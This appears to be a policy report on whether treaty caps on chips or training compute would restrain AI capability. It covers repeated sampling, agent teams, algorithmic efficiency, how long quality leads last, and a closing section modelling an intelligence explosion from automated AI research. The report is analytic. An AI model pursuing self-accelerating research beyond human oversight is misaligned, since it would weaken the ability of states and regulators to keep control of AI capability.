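Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *When More Sampling Hurts* why the simple formula overestimates the gain from repeated attempts. Suppose a model solves an average of 5 per cent of tasks per attempt. If it has a 5 per cent chance on each task, 27 attempts will solve about three quarters of them. If it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, 27 attempts will still solve only 5 per cent. Real collections of tasks fall between these two cases.

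GPT-6 Astra shows the same pattern on harder work. *CUA-SWE* (2026) tested it on 29 game-development tasks. It solved 11 on the first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 within three. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success on every task, it would have solved about 22 within three. That estimate is rough because there were so few tasks, but the model solved ten of the 18 on every attempt, so its abilities varied a lot from task to task.

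A better model can solve problems on which a weaker one fails repeatedly. In 2025 Epoch AI took ten problems that GPT-5 had failed on FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, and gave the model 100 more attempts at each, for a total of 132. It solved none of them. Later, in one run on the 48 problems in the hardest tier, GPT-5.2 Pro solved four that no model had solved before, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

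Running a model many times can be enough to match a stronger, closely related model. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that ten runs of GPT-5.4 together solved 38 per cent of the problems in the hardest tier, the same share as GPT-5.4 Pro. The scoring favoured the ten runs, because Epoch AI already knew the answers and could count a problem as solved if any run got it right.

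Without an answer key, more attempts may produce correct answers that the system can't identify. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 attempts on hard problems raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, from 60 to 69 per cent, but the system still chose the right answer only 38 per cent of the time. Voting among the attempts doesn't solve this. Bay and Yearick point out that a vote selects the model's most common answer, so if that answer is wrong, more attempts make the error more certain.

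Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that a judge only slightly better than chance at comparing two answers becomes reliable if it repeats the comparison often enough and its errors are independent. But no judge can choose a correct answer if the model never produced one. In 89 per cent of the repair tasks that their system failed, none of the eight attempts was correct.

### Thinking longer instead of training longer

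A state can also use its chips to let each copy work longer. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in its hacking tests, models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. Newer models gained more from larger token budgets than older ones did, according to the news site The Decoder. Extra computing helped most where agents could check their own work, for example by running code. On a medical test, going beyond the standard budget did not improve results.

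If better models also make better use of extra computing power, and two states add the same number of chips, the state with the better model will pull further ahead on tasks where working longer improves the result.

Inference compute can also replace some training, which matters for a treaty that caps only training. *FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026), by researchers at Huawei and the University of Waterloo, describes stopping a training run early and making up the lost accuracy with repeated attempts. This saved up to 92 per cent of the training compute. With that saving, a run of 10²⁴ operations, the strictest ceiling in current proposals, would match a full run of 1.25×10²⁵. Most savings would be smaller, and a result on test questions may not carry over to long tasks.

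A model is trained once but uses inference compute on every task. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a hypothesis by Villalobos and Atkinson that halving training compute while doubling inference compute leaves performance unchanged. Under that rule, a state that used a tenth of its rival's training compute would need ten times as much inference compute for each task. Its 100,000 chips would then do the work of 200,000 agents of the rival's quality instead of 2 million.

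Matching a stronger model probably takes more copies of a weaker one as tasks get harder. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which extra inference is better than extra training only when the judge that picks the answer is good and the task is easy enough.

### Teams of agents

Agents can divide a task between them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team and test. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so the experiment is a fair guide to the choices facing a state with a fixed number of chips.

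| Task | Team's result compared with a single agent's |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis, with one agent coordinating | 81% better |
| Web browsing, with agents exchanging messages | 9% better |
| Planning in a game, for every kind of team | 39 to 70% worse |

Several agents can analyse different parts of a company's accounts at the same time. But in planning, each step depends on the previous ones, so splitting the work leaves every agent with an incomplete picture and a smaller share of the budget. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where that agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in results, so these are tendencies.

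Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had up to 30 copies of small open models debate their answers. Thirty debating copies produced about as much variety as one independent agent on multiple-choice questions, and about as much as two on mathematical word problems.

Debate between the agents may have added little. When the researchers showed agents irrelevant answers to other questions, accuracy on the word problems improved about as much as when agents reconsidered their own answers. Of the changes Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing different models raised the ceiling on performance. A state with several independently developed models may therefore get more from its chips than a state with many copies of a single model.

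Coordination also uses computing power. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose and then fell as agents were added, while token use grew with the square of the team's size. At that rate, a team ten times as large uses 100 times as many tokens. Much of this research used small or old models that all talked to one another, so the limits it found may not apply to better models or better-organised teams.

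### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026 OpenAI used far more agents than any of these experiments did to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The agents proved that, under the equations of fluid flow, speeds can grow without bound in a finite time even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company had a new model, still in training, that was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on several open problems, with separate groups trying to prove and disprove the Navier–Stokes claim. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, on fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution as a starting point.

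A group with about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof 88 hours after the start. OpenAI's staff had encouraged groups to try different approaches, and they used the company's coding tool, Codex, to collect the best ideas and pass them on. They also switched the agents to an improved version of the model partway through. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

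The work suited a large team unusually well. Groups could search in different directions, and staff could redirect them and use Lean to check whether the result was correct. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with 10,000 copies of GPT-6 Astra, or with 100 copies of the new model, so nobody can say how much of the success came from the model's quality rather than the number of copies. The related problem took about 5,000 agent-hours, while Navier–Stokes took up to 880,000, which suggests that the number of copies mattered. But OpenAI started the project partly because the new model had performed much better than earlier ones.

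The agents may have benefited from outside knowledge too. OpenAI started work after hearing a rumour that others had solved two such problems. A rumour like that makes a long search look more worthwhile. The company denies that its researchers or agents saw the rival mathematicians' work, but it couldn't rule out that data from the mathematicians' use of its products had helped improve its models.

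The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, an average of about 410,000 tokens a second, or 41 per agent. At 1,000 tokens a second per chip, 410 chips would have been enough. The real number was probably much higher, because agents also use computing power to read, and a large model may write more slowly. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". If we guess that the cost was $3 million and that a chip cost $3 an hour, the money would have paid for about 11,000 chips for 88 hours. A state with 100,000 chips could then run about nine such projects at once.

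### The case for numbers

Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND thinks the number of copies matters more to national power than having the best model. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he compares AI systems to employees. With roughly ten times China's computing power, the United States could put ten times as many AI systems to work, in fields from drug discovery to AI research, though the chart in the commentary shows a smaller advantage, 77 per cent to 12. He also compares computing power to factory equipment, since a country with few production lines can still make one flagship product but can't make many.

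Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025. According to the blog Noahpinion in 2026, American models were still better, although Chinese ones had come close several times. Heim's argument is strongest when the two sides' models are about equally good, because the number of copies is then the main remaining difference. It is weaker for work that only one side's model can do.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, puts more weight on AI's diffusion, meaning its spread within a country's own economy, than on who invents the best model. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes Ding's view that the United States is preparing for a sprint when the contest will be a marathon.

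Electricity is Ding's main historical example. In the South China Morning Post interview *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding said that electrification did not raise American productivity until four decades after the first electric dynamo, because it needed other inventions. The Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity, but by 1970 the United States had spread it more widely.

Wide use of AI depends on skills, institutions and links between universities and businesses, which a chip ceiling would not limit. Adoption is also hard to measure. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told the US Senate that China was well behind the United States in adopting new technology. The Stimson Center agrees in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) that adoption will decide the contest, but thinks China may already be years ahead.

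Ding told the senators that the testimony, which was about long-term economic growth, had less bearing on military power. A secret model that could disable a rival's defences wouldn't need four decades to spread through the economy before it mattered. But armed forces also have to adopt new systems, and Ding noted that fielding a weapon first is different from using it throughout an army.

A formula from military theory gives numbers even more weight. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester argued that, in some battles, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. A force outnumbered two to one needs units four times as effective to be equally strong, because the larger force fires more shots and has more units for the enemy to destroy. Lanchester's square law assumes that every unit can aim at any enemy unit, that each side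 shifts its fire once it destroys a target and that neither side gets reinforcements. Those conditions might roughly fit two swarms of AI-guided drones. They don't fit research or hacking, where copies don't destroy one another and one success may be enough.

Even under Lanchester's law, numbers multiply quality and can't replace it, because units that never hit anything add no strength. Similarly, Pruet and colleagues propose measuring a country's AI resources by its "National Inference Compute", the rate at which it can produce tokens "at a given quality". A billion tokens from a weak model therefore don't count the same as a billion from a strong one.

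Pruet and colleagues also describe a military case in which quality has a threshold. Some moves look attractive but prove to be traps several decisions later. A commander whose AI can plan that far ahead can set traps that the other side's AI can't foresee. If a model looks only four decisions ahead, running more copies won't reveal a trap that closes on the sixth, unless the copies can divide the search and combine what they find.

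### What a ceiling on chips would restrain

A ceiling on chips would mainly limit how much AI work a state can do at once. If it cut the state in the example from 100,000 chips to 10,000, the number of agents would fall from 2 million to 200,000. With the 99 per cent model and 27 agents per task, the state could work on about 7,400 tasks at a time instead of 74,000. The cut would reduce the economic advantage that Heim describes and the number of hacking attempts or experiments on new models the state could run in parallel.

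But the state could still do almost any single task. Even 10,000 chips might be nearly enough for another project on the scale of Navier–Stokes, if the estimate based on the cost of Navier–Stokes is about right. A ceiling low enough to prevent such a project would also rule out much of the ordinary use of AI in a large economy. The number of chips needed for a given task is also falling, so the ceiling would have to keep coming down.

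Equal ceilings would also favour the side with the better model. The side with the weaker model could otherwise buy more chips to make 27 attempts for each one its rival makes, but under a ceiling it would have to divert chips from its other work. Kissinger expected the 1972 launcher freeze to favour the United States for the same reason. A state with a slightly weaker model might therefore accept a chip ceiling only if it expected to catch up, or if its own ceiling was higher, as the Soviet Union's was for launchers in 1972.

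The claim that AI advantage lies mainly in quality is therefore too broad. A large lead in chips may be worth more than a modest lead in quality for work that divides into many parts and is easy to check, such as searching a state's own software for flaws. But no realistic number of chips would make up for lower quality on long tasks that the weaker model almost never completes.

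## How fast does a fixed limit on computing power weaken?

A treaty that caps training at 10²⁴ operations still lets effective compute rise as developers' methods become more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, a run of 10²⁴ operations has an effective compute of 3×10²⁴ after one year, 9×10²⁴ after two and 2.7×10²⁵ after three. By then, a developer who obeyed the cap could build a model that would have taken 27 times as many operations when the treaty began.

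To hold ability constant, the parties would have to divide the cap by 27, to about 3.7×10²² operations. The lower cap would be harder to police, because sixteen H100 chips could reach it in less than four weeks, while they need almost two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

### Slow and fast estimates

The tripling figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated how much less training compute developers needed each year to reach the same performance.

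Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found a slower rate by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text. They trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text, then compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests. The newest recipe and text together were about 15 times as efficient as the oldest, a gain of 1.57 times per year.

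Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, now favours a faster rate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's best guess is a factor of 10 a year when all training is included, with an 80 per cent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute of a 10²⁴ run after three years | Cap that would hold ability constant | Time for a fixed cap to lose half its strength |
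|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times (Patel and Han) | 3.9×10²⁴ | 2.6×10²³ | 18 months |
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues) | 2.7×10²⁵ | 3.7×10²² | 7.6 months |
| 10 times (Ho's later guess) | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ | 3.6 months |

At the fastest of these rates, the strictest cap in current treaty proposals would in three years allow as much as the most permissive one does today. Sixteen H100s could reach the lowered cap of 10²¹ FLOP in 17 hours.

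The estimates differ partly because they cover different kinds of training. The two slower ones cover only pre-training, the main training run. Ho's later guess includes post-training, but developers publish so little about what they spend on it that nobody can work out a reliable trend. Patel and Han also used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, and they acknowledge that some methods help only in larger models.

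There is little data on any kind of training. A common approach is to pick a level of ability and look for models that reach it with less and less compute, but a line through a handful of models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 244 million. Statistical models smooth out such cases but rely on assumptions. The 2024 study assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. With updated data, its 95 per cent confidence interval for the yearly improvement in efficiency runs from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 64.

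*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another measures the price of running models, not the compute needed to train them.

Some of the measured gain also depends on a stronger model already existing. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. Researchers usually don't count the compute used to train the teacher. If a treaty didn't count it either, a state could distil a large model trained before the cap took effect, and pass much of its ability on to new models that stayed under the cap.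 Distillation alone would not make the new models more capable than their teacher.

### Could researchers find better methods under a cap?

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a cap on computing power might slow the search for better methods as well as limit the models themselves. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute past discoveries took. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 innovations in the pre-training of two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and of the three earlier models they built on. The list includes only methods the developers used, regardless of how often other methods had been cited.

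For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total operations used to train all the models in the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the hardware. The paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, used about 4×10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be tested without a full training run. But some of them still needed a lot of hardware, such as a method of spreading training across many chips that used the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

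Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps. A limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half, as would a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that they probably need to be combined with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

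The caps in treaty proposals are much higher than GPT-2's compute. The most compute-intensive innovation in Barnett's table took 3.85×10²³ operations, so the experiments behind each of the 36 innovations would have fitted under a cap of 10²⁴.

Newer innovations used more computing power, however. A cap of 10²¹ operations would have allowed 18 of the 36, but none of the eight from 2024. If we leave out the nine that used almost no operations, the compute used per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year. Computing per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips explain just part of the growth. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level could begin to slow research.

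The published experiments leave out failed attempts, earlier work and later tests at larger scale, and Barnett could not include the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google. These omissions make innovation seem to need less computing power than it did. But researchers under a cap would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for ideas that need less computing power. They could also run a few chips for longer, which makes a limit on hardware weaker than it appears.

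### Methods that pay off only at scale

A few innovations seem to have mattered far more than the others, though Barnett's count gives them all the same weight. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 that the 2024 study found. They trained small models, removed or replaced one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed.

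At the smallest scale, all the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for better data, tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens) and other methods they had not tested raised the total to about 76, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains when they made the models larger. Before the Transformer, many language models used a design called the LSTM. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. The researchers projected this trend to 1.3×10²² operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023. In that projection, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers made training 352 times as efficient.

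A second improvement also mattered more at larger scales. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Correcting the balance added a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes together account for 88 per cent of the projected total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency seems to improve by about 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer of the same scale. The apparent improvement comes from the growth in compute, which a cap would stop. If most progress works like this, a fixed cap would weaken more slowly than past rates of progress imply.

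The usual assumption is that ability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme alternative, min(A, T) × T, in which better methods help only up to the scale of the available computing power. Suppose a treaty fixes T at 100 units. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles ability, but raising it from 100 to 300 adds nothing. Under this formula, a fixed cap would weaken as methods improve, but only until A reaches T.

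The same work offers a reason not to rely on that. Developers may have favoured methods suited to large models because they expected more compute each year. If a treaty stopped that growth, they would have a reason to look for methods that work at a fixed scale.

The results are also uncertain because the experiments were small. The largest model had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the projection extends the trend about 100,000-fold. The 2024 study looked for improvements that grow with scale and found them negligible, but it relied on records of existing models, which are poor evidence for detecting such improvements. Epoch AI adds that AI has recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

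Patel and Han's result is evidence that data matters. Between 2019 and 2025, better training text alone made their models 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made them 3.7 times as efficient. They measured these gains at a fixed amount of compute, which resembles conditions under a cap. However, that amount was 100,000 times smaller than 10²⁴, and large models may benefit less from carefully chosen text because they have the capacity to learn from nearly everything. Most of the data gains also came from filtering the same public web pages, which developers can do only a limited number of times.

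A gain of 1.5 to 3 times a year therefore seems a reasonable guess for pre-training under a cap. Post-training and AI systems that do research themselves could make it faster. Patel and Han pass on a suggestion by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could speed up work on data by trying different mixtures and seeing which worked. Ho expects a shortage of compute to hold such systems back, but still sees about a 15 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year of automating AI research, which would be too fast for any schedule for lowering a cap to keep up with.

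Barnett's and Gundlach's findings are more compatible than they first appear. The Transformer was the most valuable improvement that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and among those in Barnett's catalogue that took the least computing power to develop. A cap of 10²⁴ would have allowed 25,000 projects of that size. But the cap would have limited how much anyone gained from the Transformer, because its advantage kept growing with scale. Researchers might also overlook a method that looks ordinary in small tests.

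### Cheaper answers from the same chips

A ceiling on chips also weakens as developers find methods that complete the same task with fewer operations. The price of using AI gives a first indication of how quickly this happens. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculates the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and finds that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a 75 per cent score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

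Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by about 75-fold a year. Two years later, they fall 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competitors catch up.

Recent models show the same pattern. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, found in September that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on its main index at about 40 per cent of the cost per task, and on its coding-agent index at about 60 per cent.

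A lower price can also reflect cheaper chips or smaller profit margins, neither of which lets a fixed number of operations do more work. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress*. They found that the price of a given score fell five- to ten-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To reduce the effect of competition, they looked at open models, which any company with suitable hardware can offer, leaving sellers little room for mark-ups. They then divided the fall in price by the fall in hardware costs, and estimated that better methods contributed about a three-fold fall a year.

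That figure is more useful for a ceiling on chips. The state with 100,000 chips in the earlier example could run 2 million agents at once. If its methods become three times as efficient each year, the same chips could do the work of 6 million agents after one year and 54 million after three. Using the 13-fold fall in price instead would give 26 million after one year, but that includes savings that could be spent on extra chips, which the treaty would not allow.

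A treaty that counts chips but ignores their speed also weakens as hardware improves. Counting operations per second would be better but could still miss some of the growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. An agent's speed also depends on memory and the connections between chips, which could keep improving under a limit on operations per second alone.

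A ceiling on chips would restrain the newest abilities more than older ones. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and reasoned for longer. On the GPQA Diamond benchmark, higher spending accounted for about half of the measured progress. A state under the ceiling might therefore have enough chips to run only a few copies of its best model at first. In an example from Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it could cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Costs may eventually fall more slowly, because a model probably needs some minimum size to do a given task.

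Some AI abilities may soon run on hardware that no treaty would count. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier on several tests.

### Laws that count training operations

Governments already use training compute to decide which models need closer attention. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Both laws impose duties on developers of larger models but don't forbid the models, and algorithmic progress weakens these thresholds in the same way as a treaty cap. If efficiency triples every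 year, a run of about 1.1×10²⁴ operations in August 2026 could produce a model as capable as one that took 10²⁵ two years earlier, and the EU's presumption would not apply to it.

Reasoning models have made the number of training operations a poorer guide to ability. Developers train these models to work through a problem before answering. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the approaches that succeed. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as ordinary models would from about ten times the training compute. A reasoning model trained with a little over 10²⁴ operations might therefore match an ordinary model at the EU threshold, at least on those tests.

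Epoch AI found a similar change in its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Some of the difference may come from greater spending on the reasoning models.

The extra training does count towards both thresholds. The California law expressly includes reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning, and the EU's includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. If a developer uses 8×10²⁴ operations to pre-train a model and another 3×10²⁴ to train it to reason, the total is 1.1×10²⁵ and the model crosses the EU threshold. As companies use more computing power for reinforcement learning, more models will cross it this way.

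Neither threshold counts the computing that a finished model uses to answer questions. A company could run a model ten times as long on each problem and get better results without changing its training total. The company could also plan for this from the start and train the model less, as in the Huawei and Waterloo experiments. To account for this computing, a regulator would have to decide how long a model should run on each problem during tests, because a model that is safe when run briefly can be dangerous when run for longer.

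The EU law partly allows for this by letting the European Commission change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and designate a model below it as a systemic risk. But it would be hard to schedule reductions in advance. Depending on which end of Ho's range is right, a threshold of 10²⁵ should fall to 5×10²⁴ or 2×10²³ within a year. If regulators chose the lower figure and progress turned out to be slow, they would impose duties on many models weaker than any the law was meant to cover.

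## Does a lead in quality last long enough to be decisive?

Huntington (1958) argued in *Arms Races* that states are safer competing to build better weapons than to build more of them. He compared a race in numbers to a marathon, in which the side with more money and determination pulls ahead and usually stays there. The cost of such a race rises every year, so governments stir up hostility to justify it, and eventually the public may prefer a war to continuing the race.

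A race in quality is like a series of sprints, each from a new starting line, because a new type of weapon makes large stocks of the old type much less useful. It involves scientists more than the general public, and it needn't increase military spending. British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden battleships.

Huntington gave two reasons why a lead in quality never lasts. Separate laboratories working on the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time. A new weapon also takes years to go from design to mass production, so news leaks and the rival can start its own programme before the leader has enough weapons to win a war. The first four examples below are Huntington's. MIRVs came after his essay but fit the pattern.

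| Innovation | Leader | Time until the rival had one |
|---|---|---|
| Fast steam battleship, 1850 | France | 2 years |
| Ironclad, 1859 | France | 13 months |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | United States | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1952 | United States | 10 months |
| First MIRV flight test, 1968 | United States | 5 years |

Britain launched its first ironclad 13 months after France did, but catching up took longer. France had at least as many ironclads as Britain until 1865.

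Huntington and Gerard Smith both thought that an arms agreement pushes competition towards whatever it leaves unrestricted. Smith warned about this effect, but Huntington welcomed it when the agreement limited numbers, because the two sides would then compete in quality, which he considered safer. He feared that a ban on building and testing ICBMs might be disastrous if it led to a race in aircraft and bases. He also thought governments could control numbers more easily than science. By this reasoning, the SALT launcher freeze steered competition in the right direction, and an AI agreement that capped chips but not models would do the same.

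### How good was Huntington's evidence?

Huntington's formal conclusion was weaker than the argument leading up to it. He wrote that a race in numbers is more likely than a race in quality to come to a definite end, whether in war, an agreement or victory for one side.

When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987, its editor classified the twelve races on Huntington's list that had already ended. Four of the six races purely about numbers ended in war, compared with one of the six in which quality also played a part. But the editor counted the naval race between Britain and Germany, one of the other five, as having petered out in 1912, two years before the two countries went to war.

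All six races that involved quality also involved numbers. Colin Gray, a strategist who wrote about arms races in the 1970s, objected to Huntington's theory on the grounds that modern races mix the two. If he is right, it is hard to know whether the competition in quality or the competition in numbers kept the peace.

Jennings (1974), in *The US/Soviet Arms Competition*, tested the theory for the National War College. Jennings defined a race in numbers as one in which arms grew by at least 5 per cent a year for three years and the rival followed, and a race in quality as one in which new types of weapon replaced old ones about every five years. The most intense race in numbers under this definition ran from 1949 to 1953, which included the years when polls found Americans most afraid of war. Long-range nuclear forces went through six revolutionary changes in 28 years, so they met the definition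 of a race in quality for the whole period.

As Huntington had predicted, fear of war declined and the two sides approached parity as the competition shifted towards quality. But Jennings gave the theory only qualified support, because the Soviet Union also had to move forces to its border with China and both sides feared nuclear retaliation. Jennings agreed that no race is purely about numbers or purely about quality. The Soviet Union sometimes seemed to use larger numbers to make up for lower quality, much as a state might run more copies of a weaker AI model.

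Jeremy Stone, the federation's director, raised a different problem in a commentary printed with the essay. A government that gets ahead might not wait for its rival to catch up "before pushing its luck". Huntington's theory covers many rounds of innovation, but a single lead can be decisive if it lasts long enough to use.

### How long do AI leads last?

The competition between American AI companies looks a lot like Huntington's series of dashes. On 9 November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. By 17 November GPT-6.2 Astra was about level with it.

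Earlier leads were small too. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a two-point lead equals less than two months of progress. GPT-6 Astra also trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, first overall on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design and cybersecurity, but they judged it bad at software engineering.

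These companies are all in one country, but a treaty would be between states. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter export controls, estimates that American models are about eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It also estimates that AI hacking ability doubles roughly every five months, so an eight-month lead would mean about a threefold advantage in hacking ability. The gap may be smaller for open-weight models, which anyone can download. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson estimated that these were four months behind the best closed models.

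Distillation helps keep these leads short. A company that is behind can train its own model on a leading model's answers and get some of the benefit of the leader's reinforcement learning without paying for it. IFP cites an American industry estimate that preventing distillation could add about seven months to the lead over China, nearly doubling it. That figure may be too high, because the companies that made the estimate would benefit from government help against distillation.

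Distillation works less well when a small model learns from a much larger one, and copying answers won't by itself put the follower ahead. Stealing the leader's weights would be far more effective, since the thief could run the same model immediately. IFP says AI companies can't yet keep out the most capable state-backed hackers.

IFP attributes the United States' eight-month lead to its having about ten times as much computing power as China. If that is right, equal ceilings on chips would shorten the lead, while distillation could continue much as before. A limit on numbers would then narrow the gap in quality as well as in numbers.

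Public comparisons can understate a lead because they cover only models that outsiders can test. OpenAI, for example, solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a model it had not released. Suppose Chinese models are eight months behind the best public American ones, and American companies use their new models privately for four months before releasing them. The real lead is then a year, unless Chinese companies also hold models back. Distillation can't close the additional four-month gap, because Chinese companies can't get the private model's answers.

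### When AI does the research

A company could use a private model to help build the next one, which might turn a short lead into a large one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out this argument. Its authors include researchers from universities, OpenAI and Anthropic.

1. AI systems take over more of the work of AI research. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that models completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.
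2. Once models are as good as expert researchers, a company can use its chips as a research staff. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. If a model needs 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work, that is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.
3. These automated researchers find methods that make models cheaper to run or more capable.
4. The same chips can then do the work of a larger or better research staff, which finds the next improvements sooner.

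Whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research effort. A standard formula from economics is:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if λ/β is above 1. Researchers call this ratio the returns to research effort, or r. If r is below 1, progress slows even though the automated workforce keeps growing.

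Chan and colleagues use estimates by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Two of the three 90 per cent intervals include values below 1, so the data don't rule out a slowdown. With average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 months and the ninth about two weeks, and after roughly 17 months AI research would be moving more than ten times as fast as today.

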